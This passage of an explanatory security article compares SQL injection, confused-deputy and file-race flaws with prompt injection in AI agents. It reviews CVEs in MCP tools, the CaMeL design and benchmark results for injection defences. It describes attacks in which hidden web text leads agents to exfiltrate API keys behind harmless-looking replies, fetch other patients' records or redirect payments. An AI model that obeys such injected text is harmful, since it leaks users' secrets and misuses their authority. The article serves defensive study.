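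The researchers concluded that languages and platforms would have to prevent these flaws by design. In David C's account, something like that happened to SQL injection. Attacks peaked around 2010, a decade of breaches led to better defaults, and the flaw is now rare in websites. SQL injection's second place in the 2025 ranking seems to contradict this account. Both could be true if most of the recent records come from small or poorly maintained products, since a flaw in an obscure plug-in counts as much as one in a major product. The earlier shift towards less popular programs fits that explanation.

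### The same flaws in agent tools

GitHub published CVE-2025-68144, another flaw in mcp-server-git, on the same day as the path-traversal flaw CVE-2025-68145. MITRE's copy of the CVE record (2025) labels CVE-2025-68144 as argument injection (CWE-88), which is related to shell injection but needs no shell. Two of the server's tools, one that compares versions of a project and one that switches between them, passed the caller's text straight to git, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025). The text was supposed to name a version, but if it began with a hyphen, git treated it as an option that changes what git does. Some options write to files, so a caller could overwrite files on the machine with a tool that should only have displayed differences.

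Version 2025.12.18 fixes the flaw by rejecting any argument that begins with a hyphen, then having git confirm that the argument refers to a real version in the repository. The second check is stronger because it accepts only known good values, whereas phf tried to list all the bad ones. Removing one interpreter may not be enough. Passing arguments as a list keeps text away from the shell, but git also interprets those arguments and gives a leading hyphen special meaning.

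CVE-2025-6514 affected mcp-remote, a program that lets agent applications designed for local tool servers connect to remote ones. When a remote server requires a login, it sends mcp-remote the address of its login page, and mcp-remote opens that page in the user's browser. The security company JFrog disclosed in July 2025 that mcp-remote did not check the address first. On Windows, the address went through a command interpreter, so a malicious server could run a command on the user's computer by hiding it in the address. Version 0.1.16 cleans the address before opening it. The server attacked the software that connected to it, whereas in the web cases a visitor attacked the server. Developers who think of a tool server as part of their own system may not realise that an address it sends is untrusted input.

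Both flaws are literal recurrences, because a script in the model's place would have been just as exposed. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) tried to separate such flaws from those that depend on a model. They define an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability as one that a language model triggers through its actions, such as writing code or choosing a tool. An LLM-ecosystem vulnerability is also a flaw in a system that uses a language model, but an attacker can exploit it without the model doing anything.

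The researchers started with 230 open-source components listed on huntr, a platform that pays people for reporting flaws in AI software, and found 2,888 distinct vulnerability records for them. Five researchers traced the path of each attack and labelled each record independently before discussing their disagreements. They set aside 2,772 records as unrelated to language models. Of the remaining 116, they classed 75 as LLM-ecosystem vulnerabilities and 41 as LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities. The 41 are only 1.4% of the records collected, and an earlier dataset that the study cites had an even smaller share, 11 of 1,229. The 41 divide as follows:

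- in 20, a program ran code or an expression that the model had written
- in 7, a program ran a database query that the model had written
- in 7, the model chose a tool or filled in its arguments in a harmful way
- in 4, a program displayed the model's output unsafely, much as in cross-site scripting
- in 3, a program parsed the model's output or passed it on unsafely

In most of these cases, an old kind of interpreter ran the model's output. LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, had a component that answered arithmetic questions by having the model write a Python expression and then running it (CVE-2023-29374). If a script had replaced the model and returned a hostile expression, the harm would have been the same, so this flaw is literal by the replacement test. The study still includes it among the 41 because it counts flaws where the attack has to go through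 the model, even if the surrounding code would be unsafe without one. Forecasters therefore cannot use 41 as a count of structural recurrences.

They also cannot find these flaws by searching for CWE-1427, the label for prompt injection. Four older labels, for code injection, SQL injection, command injection and injection in general, account for 65.9% of the 41. Just over half of the 41 were critical, a higher share than among other flaws, but the study reports the difference inconsistently. In the abstract, it is 15.5 percentage points for ecosystem flaws and 30.3 for conventional ones, while in the body it is 28.8 and 35.1.

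Ma, Rong and colleagues also tested how well 20 combinations of repair program and language model could fix the flaws. On average, 72.3% of the patches passed only the security tests or only the tests of normal function, so they either broke the feature or left the flaw open. Defences against prompt injection have much the same difficulty.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Simon Willison, a software developer, named prompt injection in September 2022 and compared it with SQL injection from the start. An example from David C. shows the resemblance. A recruiter's software instructs a model to score a CV against a job's requirements, then adds the CV to the prompt. The candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it. As on the library's website, the software joins a developer's text to a stranger's and sends both as one string.

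MITRE's catalogue reflects the same view, since it places CWE-1427 beneath the general entry for command injection. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also once suggested that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). Two years after that suggestion, in December 2025, David C objected to the comparison on the NCSC's blog.

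David C points out that a prepared statement works only because a database handles commands and data differently. A language model receives a single sequence of tokens (short pieces of text) and predicts the next one from all those before it, whether they came from the developer or from the CV. Developers can put markers around outside text or train a model to prioritize the developer's instructions. These measures make the model less likely to follow hostile text, but it still can.

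Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that SQL has a formal grammar that lets a parser tell a command from a value, while ordinary language has no equivalent. They cite measurements by Zverev and colleagues in which neither prompting nor further training reliably taught models to keep instructions and data apart.

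Injection is also harder to prevent in agents because they often have to follow instructions they find along the way, whereas a database never has to run an author's name as a command. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a checkout page that tells the shopper to log in first. An agent that ignored every outside instruction could not complete the purchase. Even a perfect method of marking outside text would therefore not settle which of its instructions the agent should follow.

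### Separation outside the model

Narisetty and colleagues accept that the model cannot keep instructions and data apart, but they draw a more hopeful lesson from the older flaws. Developers overcame SQL injection by changing the structure of the system, not by getting better at recognising hostile queries, and the software around a language model can have a protective structure too. Telephone companies similarly moved their control signals to a separate channel after callers learned to imitate the control tones that travelled on the same line as their voices.

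In an agent, the equivalent is a fixed program between the model and its tools, which checks each call against a policy regardless of what the model has read. Security engineers have called such a program a reference monitor since the 1970s. It has to check every action, resist tampering and be small enough for people to verify. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, proposes treating the model as an operating system treats an unknown program, which may request anything but receives only what the rules allow. The paper also conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences inside the model. This is unproved and extrapolates from a long series of broken defences.

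The two sides partly agree. David C also recommends safeguards that do not depend on a model, and suggests a rule from a discussion between Willison and the developer Baibhav Bista that a model reading text from some party should have only that party's privileges. They still disagree about what counts as a fix. An outside check can block a forbidden payment, but it cannot prevent hostile text from misleading the model. It therefore gives little help to a recruiter who only wants a score for a CV, because the harm there is a wrong score.

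### How CaMeL works

CaMeL is the closest design to a prepared statement for agents. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published it in 2025. It uses two models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs a program line by line.

1. The privileged model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that reads the file, extracts the account number and the amount, and sends the money.
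2. The interpreter starts the program and reads the file.
3. The quarantined model receives the text of the bill and returns the account number and the amount. It has no access to tools.
4. The interpreter keeps a record for each value of where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before the payment, the interpreter checks the arguments and their records against a security policy, and goes ahead only if the policy allows it.

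The program from the first step is like the query with its placeholder, and the account number and amount are like the values supplied later. If the bill contains an instruction to change the user's password, the password doesn't change, because the program has no such step and the model that wrote it was never given the bill.

The program has a field for the account number, however, so it will accept a false one from the bill, and only the policy can stop the payment. A policy that allowed payments only to accounts the user has named would block the fraud, but it would also block many legitimate bills. Somebody has to write such policies for each kind of work, and their strictness largely determines how useful the agent remains.

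The CaMeL paper also demonstrates side channels in the system, through which private information can leak without any forbidden call. For instance, if a program fetches a web page once for every item in a private list, the page's owner can count the visits to learn how many items the list contains.

### What CaMeL costs

The CaMeL paper tests the system on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated banking, travel and office tasks while reading files and messages that may contain hostile text. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that none of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens, which roughly determine what a model costs to run.

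Later tests found a much larger drawback. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the original code and policies with five other models, on 57 AgentDojo tasks and 389 task-attack combinations. Its attacks were adaptive, with another language model revising the hostile text over six rounds based on how often earlier versions had worked.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CaMeL |
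|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

CaMeL nearly eliminated successful attacks, but in runs without any attack, the agents completed between 25 and 51 percentage points fewer tasks with it. For Claude-Haiku-4.5, that loss outweighed the security benefit, at least on this benchmark, because few attacks succeeded against it even without CaMeL.

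How much CaMeL reduced task completion depended heavily on the kind of task. With GPT-5.4-mini and Claude-Haiku-4.5, CaMeL completed as many travel tasks as the undefended agent. In tasks set in Slack, a workplace messaging service, the completion rate fell from 95.2% to 42.9% with GPT-5.4-mini and from 95.2% to 23.8% with Claude-Haiku-4.5. Most travel requests specified everything the agent had to do, but every Slack request left some detail, or even the action itself, to be found in a message or web page. Programs written in advance plausibly work poorly when such information is missing from the request.

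All seven successful attacks on GPT-5.4-mini with CaMeL occurred in the travel tasks. This may be because one of the attacks in those tasks aims only to make the agent recommend a particular hotel, which CaMeL is not designed to prevent.

To test this weakness, Li and colleagues built AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require an agent to change its plan along the way. They calculated that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks do. CaMeL completed none of the AgentDyn tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. No attack succeeded either, but that isn't evidence of security when the agent completes no tasks. The researchers attribute the failures to CaMeL's fixed program. A coding agent fixing a bug from a stranger's report would face the same difficulty, because it cannot know which files to change until it has read the report.

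### Other defences in 2026

Ma, Li and colleagues tested nine other defences. The table shows six of them with GPT-4o-mini, an older model that is easy to attack, so the differences between defences are clear. The fixed attack is AgentDojo's standard hostile text.

| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
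| Spotlighting | Marks outside text for the model | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| PIGuard | Removes sentences that look like attacks | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | Has a trained model remove hostile instructions | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | Checks each tool call against rules for the task | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | Holds the agent to a plan, with a model to judge departures | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
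| ROPE | Blocks a call if a sensitive value came from outside text | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |

PIGuard's results show how a fixed test can mislead. It stopped every standard attack, but more than a quarter of the adaptive ones succeeded. One successful attack used a realistic bill with the attacker's account number on it. The bill contained no instructions, so a filter that looks for commands would have nothing to detect.

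How much of the task users leave open also matters. Adaptive attacks got past PIGuard 17.3% of the time when users named the action and all its details. When users left the choice of action to outside text, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list, the attacks got past it 54.2% of the time, although this group had only 24 test cases. Progent and ROPE kept attack success low for both kinds of request.

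On AgentDyn's open-ended tasks, however, a GPT-4o-mini agent completed only 6.7% with Progent, compared with 46.7% undefended. ROPE completed 43.3% and let 2.9% of adaptive attacks through, easily the best balance between task completion and security in these results. But four of AutoDojo's six authors also developed ROPE, so an independent test would be valuable.

Li and colleagues obtained their most encouraging result from Meta SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama model trained to follow the user and disregard instructions in data. It completed 55% of AgentDyn's tasks when there was no attack, and 9% of attacks succeeded, but those attacks did not adapt to the defence. Narisetty and colleagues report that Nasr and colleagues, using adaptive attacks, succeeded against the same model 96% of the time and against most of the twelve defences they tested more than 90% of the time. All twelve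 relied on prompts, training or filters, so these results do not show how well outside checks would withstand equally determined attackers.

Narisetty and colleagues made a small start on that question by testing Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Progent reduced the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed with Progent in mind succeeded 2.6% of the time. They used only one handmade template and say that stronger automated attacks remain to be tried.

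*Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that four kinds of attack took over agents built on nine open models in 82% to 100% of cases. Simple defences in common use, such as warnings in the prompt, made little difference, and repeating the user's request after the outside text raised the takeover rate by about one percentage point for one model. Zhu and colleagues had more success with a detector that examines the model's internal activity just before it calls a tool. The detector is also a learned component, so it will need the same adaptive tests that defeated the filters.

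Newer models are harder to attack even without added defences. In AutoDojo's tests, adaptive attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time against an undefended Claude-Haiku-4.5 and 52.4% against GPT-4o-mini. But a low success rate for a single attempt can understate the risk from repeated attempts. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a late-2025 model, working as a coding agent. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

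If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 38% over ten attempts and 99% over a hundred. The lower results suggest that in some situations almost any number of attempts will fail, while in others a few are enough. An attacker who can easily send hostile text to many agents only has to find the vulnerable ones.

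## Programs misled into misusing their authority

The harm an injected instruction can do is limited by the permissions of the program that follows it. Operating-system designers encountered the permissions side of this problem in the 1970s. Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The paper's title became the name for this class of vulnerability.

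### The compiler and the billing file

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, in a system directory called SYSX. Customers could run it and name a file to receive optional debugging output. Tymshare also wanted to know which language features people used, so its engineers made the compiler record statistics in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To make this possible, they let the compiler write to any file in its own directory. The same directory held BILL, the billing records. The loss took four steps:

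1. A user ran the compiler and gave (SYSX)BILL as the name of the file for debugging output.
2. The compiler passed that name to the operating system and asked to open the file for writing.
3. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and opened the file.
4. The compiler wrote the debugging output over the billing records.

Hardy considered the obvious repairs and rejected them. The compiler could have refused file names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could have refused names in SYSX, but somebody with legitimate access to that directory might want the output there, and the name SYSX did not exist when the programmers wrote the code. A list of sensitive files would have needed an update for each new file. The code for debugging output was correct until the engineers gave the compiler an extra permission for an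 unrelated purpose.

The compiler had the permissions of whoever ran it, plus permission from Tymshare to write in SYSX. The programmers knew which of the two each line of code should rely on, but they had no way to specify it, because the operating system checked every request against all of the compiler's permissions. Under this kind of ambient authority, someone who supplies a name can make a program use permissions that they do not have themselves, as the user did here by naming a file that the compiler then opened with Tymshare's permission.

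Tymshare's first repair was a system call that let a program choose which authority to use for a request. The compiler could then open the debugging file with only the user's permissions, and an attempt to open BILL that way would fail. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the system had permissions other than file access. The rules for opening a file were already complicated, with fourteen "ands" and "ors" when Hardy last wrote them down.

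Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies an object and grants permission to use it. The compiler would start with a capability for STAT, and a user who wanted debugging output would pass it a capability for the output file. A user without permission to write to BILL would have no capability for that file, and the compiler's own capability would cover only STAT, so the attack would fail without any check in the compiler. Unix does something similar when a user redirects a program's output to a file. The command shell opens the file with the user's permissions and gives the program the open file instead of its name.

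Hardy's colleagues had feared that capabilities would fill most of the storage. But Hardy reported that, in practice, capability systems were usually smaller than equivalent systems based on access lists, because one mechanism replaced many. Hardy's company made KeyKOS, a capability system, so his assessment was not neutral.

### The same structure on later platforms

The table shows who plays each part in Hardy's case and in four later ones.

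| Platform | Deputy | Authority | Who misleads the deputy, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-sharing | Compiler | Permission to write in the system directory | A user, by naming the billing file |
| Web | Browser | The visitor's login cookies | A hostile site, by triggering a request to another site |
| Android | App with sensitive permissions | The permissions that the phone's owner gave it | An app without them, by sending a message |
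| Cloud | Server that relays or fetches web requests | Its place on the internal network and its cloud permissions | An outsider, by supplying an internal address |
| Ethereum | Wallet contract | Control of its owner's money | A hostile contract that the owner has called |

Zeller and Felten (2008), in *Cross-Site Request Forgeries*, explained the web version. When Alice logs in to her bank, the site gives her browser a cookie, a short identifier that the browser attaches to every later request to that site. If Alice then opens a hostile page, code in the page can make her browser send a request to the bank. The browser attaches the cookie, so the request looks to the bank like a valid one from a logged-in customer. Browsers stop one site from reading another site's data, but this doesn't prevent the attack, because the attacker only needs to send the request.

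Zeller and Felten demonstrated cross-site request forgery against ING Direct, a large American savings bank. Their forged requests opened a new account in the customer's name, moved savings into it, added the attacker as a payee and sent the money. Encryption didn't prevent the attack because the browser encrypted the forged requests too. They found serious flaws in four major sites after looking at about ten, although such flaws had been rare in CVE records.

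A website can defend itself by putting an unpredictable secret in its own forms and rejecting any request that lacks it. Waterken's *The Confused Deputy rides again!* describes this as a move from ambient to explicit authority, because the request must now carry something that the browser does not add automatically. The secret does not stop clickjacking, in which a hostile site loads the bank's real page, makes it transparent, and lays it over something like a game. The visitor tries to click on the game but presses the bank's button, and the request includes the correct secret. Waterken's solution is to put a secret in the page's address as well, so that the attacker cannot load the page.

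Android gave each app its own permissions, but it also let apps send messages to each other. The Settings app, for example, had a component that switched Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and location tracking on or off when it received a message that the user had pressed a button. *Permission Re-Delegation* (Felt, Wang and colleagues, 2011) showed that this component accepted the message from any other app. An app that the user had never allowed to control those functions could therefore do so through Settings.

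Felt and colleagues examined 16 system apps, 756 popular free apps and 100 popular paid apps. Of these 872 apps, 320 (37%) had sensitive permissions and an unprotected background component that other apps could contact. This combination makes the flaw possible but not certain. The researchers then searched the 11 system apps among the 320 for vulnerabilities and built working attacks on five of them, using 15 flaws. Their search tool could not follow every path through the code, so the true number was probably higher. Results also depend on the tool. A method developed by Demissie, Ceccato and Shar later found 30 vulnerable apps among 595 open-source ones, while two other tools found one and none.

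App developers had little reason to fix the problem, because it harmed the phone's owner, not the app. Felt and colleagues therefore put their defence in the operating system, which reduced an app's permissions whenever the app received a message from one with fewer permissions. This blocked all the attacks they had found, but some apps would have had to ask the owner for more permissions to keep working.

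In server-side request forgery, an outsider gets a server to send a request somewhere the outsider cannot reach. On a rented cloud machine, one such place is the metadata service, an internal address where programs on the machine collect temporary credentials. The service traditionally trusted any request that came from the machine. In 2019 an attacker got a firewall at the bank Capital One to relay requests to it, according to Wiz, a cloud security company. The firewall had far more permissions than it needed, so its credentials opened private storage, and the attacker copied nearly 30 gigabytes of data, including more than 100 million credit applications. TechTarget reported that the criminal complaint named credentials for an account ending in "WAF-Role" (WAF is short for web application firewall). Unlike the compiler in Hardy's case, which wrote one file for the attacker, the firewall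 gave away credentials that the attacker could use directly.

On Ethereum, a blockchain that runs smart contracts, a person starts a transaction by signing it, and one contract can then call another within the same transaction. A contract can look up its immediate caller, called msg.sender, or the account that started the whole transaction, called tx.origin. Suppose a wallet contract protects its payment function with this line:

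```
require(tx.origin == owner);
```

An attacker persuades the owner to call a harmless-looking contract, perhaps one that offers a free token. That contract then calls the wallet and requests a transfer. The owner started the transaction, so the check succeeds and the wallet sends the money. A check on msg.sender would stop the theft, because msg.sender is the immediate caller, which here is the attacker's contract.

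*ACLs don't* argues that access lists cannot make correct decisions when more than two parties are involved, because a request loses necessary information as it passes from one party to the next. A bank that relies on cookies can identify the customer's browser but not the hostile page that triggered the request. The wallet has the opposite problem, since it checks the person who started the chain of requests but not the contract in between.

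### Web pages that reach local tool servers

The MCP Inspector, Anthropic's tool for testing MCP servers, has a page that runs in the developer's browser and a proxy, a local program that starts servers and relays messages to them. Before version 0.14.1, the proxy accepted requests from anyone who could reach it and would run any command a request named. Lumelsky (2025), in *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector*, showed that a public web page could send such a request by addressing it to 0.0.0.0, which reached the visitor's own machine and which some browsers failed to block. An attacker could therefore take control of a developer's computer if the developer opened a malicious page while the Inspector was running.

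The browser is again the deputy, but the attack needs no cookie. The proxy trusted requests because they came from the same machine, so a hostile page only had to send its requests through a browser running there. Anthropic fixed this by adding a secret token for each session, like the secret in a web form, and a check on which website had sent the request.

Lumelsky classifies the flaw, CVE-2025-49596, as cross-site request forgery. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), the entry in a Spanish government database, lists it as missing authentication and rates its severity 9.4 out of 10. Both descriptions are reasonable, but a forecaster who counted request forgery cases by their database labels would miss one of the clearest examples in agent software.

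The token also protects against DNS rebinding, a trick that Lumelsky used in a second version of the attack. Browsers identify a website by its name, while the Domain Name System (DNS) translates that name into a network address. The attack goes as follows:

1. A developer opens a page on a site that the attacker owns, and the site's name leads to the attacker's server.
2. The attacker changes the DNS entry so that the same name leads to 127.0.0.1, the address that every computer uses for itself.
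3. The page sends another request to its own site. The browser still regards it as the same site, but the request now goes to a program on the developer's machine.
4. The page reads the reply, which the browser would normally prevent for a request to a different site.

A local server can detect this because the request still contains the attacker's site name. The official MCP software kit for TypeScript included this check, but it was off by default. NVD's *CVE-2025-66414 Detail* explains that a malicious website could therefore use a local server's tools on the user's behalf. The attack worked only if the server used HTTP and ran without authentication, which the project already advised against. Version 1.24.0, released in December 2025, fixed the flaw. GCVE (2025) shows two labels for it, neither for request forgery.

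The project's Python kit had the same weakness, which GitLab lists as fixed in version 1.23.0. In April 2026, four months after the TypeScript record, GitLab's *CVE-2026-34742* (2026) described it in the Go kit. All of these flaws are literal recurrences, because the web page can exploit them without involving a model. They also suggest that when a project offers the same component in several programming languages, a bad default in one version is a good reason to expect it in the others.

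### Agents that act on a stranger's text

The security company Quarkslab built a deliberately flawed medical assistant to demonstrate the problem in an agent. The assistant used an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, and could call a tool that retrieved any patient's medical history by patient number. When a logged-in patient named John Doe simply asked for the history of patient 2, the assistant supplied it.

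Quarkslab then added a sentence to the prompt that limited the model to the logged-in patient's record, and the same request failed. But the model still retrieved patient 2's record after reading a web page about a diabetes study that contained a hidden comment telling it to do so. Although the model was following injected text, the tool's missing authorization check is an ordinary flaw, because a script that sent the number 2 would also have received the record.

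The fix is to check that the requested number matches the logged-in patient's number. Quarkslab also gives a shorter version, in which the tool accepts no number and always takes it from the login session. As with a capability, an outsider then has no name to supply.

Developers have to remember to write such checks. In the June 2026 study *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) investigated whether popular frameworks do this for them. The study covered fixed versions of the public code of LangChain, its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the toolkit that connects agents to the payment company Stripe. For each, Mellafe Zuvic traced what happens between the model's request and the moment the tool runs, looking for a mandatory check on the values in that request.

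All of them let a developer limit which tools an agent can use, which the paper calls capability gating. (Unlike Hardy's capabilities, these are only entries in a list of tools.) None of them checked by default whether a particular call was permissible. LangChain and LlamaIndex confirmed that the tool existed and let developers add human approval. Stripe's toolkit also relied on the limits of the payment key, but within those limits it passed on whatever amount, customer or web address the model supplied. The study did not cover the software on Stripe's own servers.

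Mellafe Zuvic sent LangChain a fixed request, of the kind a misled model might produce, to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain made the change in a simulated payment system. The same request failed when it had to pass through ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's program that checks each call against the operator's rules. These rules list the permitted tools, accounts and maximum amounts, and no part of them may come from a model.

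ScopeGate rejected all 48 prepared attempts to get around it. It also rejected all 29 unauthorised calls from a language model that revised its attacks over 40 rounds, and it accepted all 10 legitimate calls. These numbers are too small to establish a low failure rate. Even if the 29 attempts had been independent, a system that let through 10% of such calls would have had about a one-in-twenty chance of blocking them all. An early version let a payment of NaN ("not a number", a special numeric value) past its payment limit, because it checked whether the amount was greater than the limit and every such comparison with NaN is false.

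Mellafe Zuvic reports a separate test of how often 27 models attempted the forbidden action when hostile text presented it as a necessary part of the user's task. Twelve cheaper models attempted it 60.3% of the time on average, and 15 flagship models 18.9%. Rates for individual models ranged from 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100% for GPT-4o-mini. In another comparison, which varied the wording, the model GLM-4.7 attempted the action 28.3% of the time after a crude instruction and every time after one tied to the task. All the examples came from one author and used a single way of delivering the hostile text, so the differences between models are more informative than the absolute rates.

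*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, February 2026) measured an attack that users would be unlikely to notice. Many assistants automatically fetch a preview of any web address in a conversation. The researchers gave an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B a prompt that contained a made-up API key, a secret that lets software use a service. The user always asked for a summary of a web page. The page contained hidden instructions for the model to verify its connection first by sending a request with the key to another address.

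They tried four places for the hidden text, such as the page's title or its description. The agent reached the page either directly or through a redirect, and the attack sent the key either whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for a total of 480 runs. The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 runs (88.1%), and in 95% of those its answer to the user looked harmless. It never contacted that server in 120 runs with ordinary pages.

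When the attacker asked for the whole key, 238 of 240 runs made contact, compared with 185 of 240 when the attacker asked for pieces. Contact did not always mean a leak. In the attacks that split the key, the first request contained part of it only 26.3% of the time. The paper gives a lower figure, 15.8%, for a leak anywhere in the first three requests. This is impossible under its own definition, because a leak in the first request is also a leak in the first three.

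The researchers then tested defences on one combination, again with 30 runs each. A warning in the prompt reduced contact from 100% to 66.7%, and markers around outside text made no difference. A list of permitted web domains stopped every request, although an attacker could get around it by using a permitted site. Two filters that examined the content of requests also reduced contact to zero, but these results are harder to interpret. With one filter, the agent made no attempts, and the paper suggests that the model avoided suspicious strings because of the monitoring. It is unclear how a filter that blocks finished requests could have changed what the model wrote.

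The 88.1% figure is a poor estimate for current products. Lan and colleagues call their success rates a lower bound because they used simple attack texts, but other parts of the design favoured the attacker, including the small model, the bare instructions and a secret placed directly in the prompt. The comparison between defences is probably more reliable, and it matches the results of tests of injection defences, where fixed checks outside the model also did better than warnings.

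### Whose authority, and what the user wants

As Lan and colleagues point out, their attack differs from the classical one, in which a deputy confuses whose authority applies to a request. Their agent had only one user, and the difficulty was telling what that user wanted, because the request for a summary and the instruction to send the key arrived in the same stream of text.

Capabilities could still have prevented the leak. If the agent's only network access had been a capability to fetch one exact address, it could not have sent the key anywhere. This works because writing a summary requires little access, and that access is predictable. Suppose instead that a user asks an agent to tidy an inbox, and a stranger writes in an email that all messages from the landlord are duplicates. The agent deletes them using a permission the user gave it for this task, so it has applied the right person's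 authority but misjudged what that person wanted.

Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, make it possible to state the limit precisely. They consider each location that an attacker wants to change, such as a billing file. A program is free of confused deputy attacks if at least one of these conditions holds for every such location:

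- its final value is the same whatever the attacker does
- the attacker could have written that final value there without the deputy

Hardy's compiler violates both conditions, because the user's input determined the contents of a file the user could not write to. With capabilities, a user can only designate an output file they could have changed anyway, which satisfies the second condition. But capabilities do not help when the deputy already holds the reference and the attacker influences what it writes. In one of the paper's examples, a deputy copies a value from a location the attacker controls into one that only the deputy can change. Rajani and colleagues compare this to SQL injection through a web server. In another example, the deputy writes 41 or 42 depending on whether the attacker sets a value to true or false.

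They prove that capabilities prevent all such attacks if the deputy never holds a reference to anything that the attacker wants to change but could not change alone. They say this restriction makes a programming language useless for almost all practical purposes. It would make an agent similarly useless, since the agent in the inbox example needs the same access that the stranger wants to exploit.

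Their alternative is to track provenance. The system labels each value with the least trusted party that influenced it, and blocks a write if that party ranks below the owner of the destination. When the labels also cover indirect influence, as in the choice between 41 and 42, this stops every attack in their model. CaMeL applies a related idea to agents by recording where values came from. But in an ordinary agent, one model reads everything, so any sentence in the prompt may have influenced any later call. Once the agent had read the stranger's bug report, strict tracking would treat every later call as the stranger's and block the repair that the developer had asked for. David C's recommendation that a model reading someone's text should have only that person's privileges has the same drawback. The Android defence that cut an app's permissions after it received a message had it too, though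 apps make much narrower requests of each other than people make of agents.

Tymshare's compiler had separate lines of code for statistics and for debugging output, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. In an agent, the same model produces every call. If it also chose the authority for each one, a component that hostile text can mislead would be making the security decision. The choice has to come from the user's request or from a policy written in advance, but a request to tidy an inbox leaves most of that choice open.

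The web had a milder form of this problem. In clickjacking, a visitor with the right authority presses a button, believing that it does something else. Zeller and Felten noted that a site could in principle stop forged requests by making users enter their password every time, but that this would be too inconvenient. But a web visitor who can see the page usually knows what a button does before pressing it, while a person who gives an agent a task often cannot know in advance which actions the task will involve.

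Rajani and colleagues allow exceptions to their rule. For example, a billing file has to depend on the customer's source code, because the size of the program affects the price, so a programmer can endorse that influence. In an agent, endorsement usually means that the user approves a call. Lan and colleagues doubt that this can work for every network request, because approving each one would remove much of the benefit of automation, and few users could tell whether a "connectivity verification" is legitimate. Users can probably judge a payment better, because the screen can show the amount and the recipient.

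## Races and checks that go out of date

Even a sound approval can fail if something changes before the system acts on it. This is called a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) race, and the clearest examples are in Unix programs that write files on a user's behalf.

### A file name that changes its meaning

Some Unix programs run with the permissions of root, the administrator's account, whoever starts them. Suppose such a program saves a log in a file that the user names. It should write there only if the user could have done so alone. Bishop and Dilger (1996), in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, give code much like this:

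```
if (access("/tmp/X", W_OK) == 0) {
    fd = open("/tmp/X", O_WRONLY);
    write(fd, log, length);
}
```

The access call asks whether the user who started the program may write to the file. The open call uses root's permissions, so it would succeed for almost any file. An attacker exploits the gap between the two calls:

1. The program calls access. The name /tmp/X leads to the attacker's own file, so the answer is yes.
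2. The attacker deletes that file and creates a link with the same name that leads to /etc/passwd, the system's password file.
3. The program calls open. The name /tmp/X now leads to the password file, which root may change.
4. The program writes the log, which can contain text of the attacker's choosing, into the password file.

Several versions of the terminal program xterm had this flaw. Like Hardy's compiler, xterm had both the user's permissions and its own, and its programmers added a check to keep the two separate. The check was correct for the file it examined, but xterm could then use a different file.

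The remedy is to open the file once, check its owner and permissions through the file descriptor, which is the number that open returns, and write through the same descriptor. The system looks up a file name again at every call, but a descriptor keeps referring to the file that was opened. An attacker can still swap the file before the program opens it, but the program then checks the swapped file and doesn't write to it. Anyone with permission can still edit the file's contents after it is opened.

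Bishop and Dilger state two conditions for an exploitable race. The program must leave an interval between two operations of which the second relies on the first, and an untrusted user must be able to change what the name refers to during that interval. For a path through directories d₁ to dₙ to a file f, they write w(I, o) for "an untrusted user can change what o refers to during interval I", and prove that

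w(I, d₁/d₂/…/dₙ/f) = w(I, d₁) or w(I, d₂) or … or w(I, dₙ) or w(I, f)

A single untrustworthy directory anywhere in the path is therefore enough to make the whole name unsafe.

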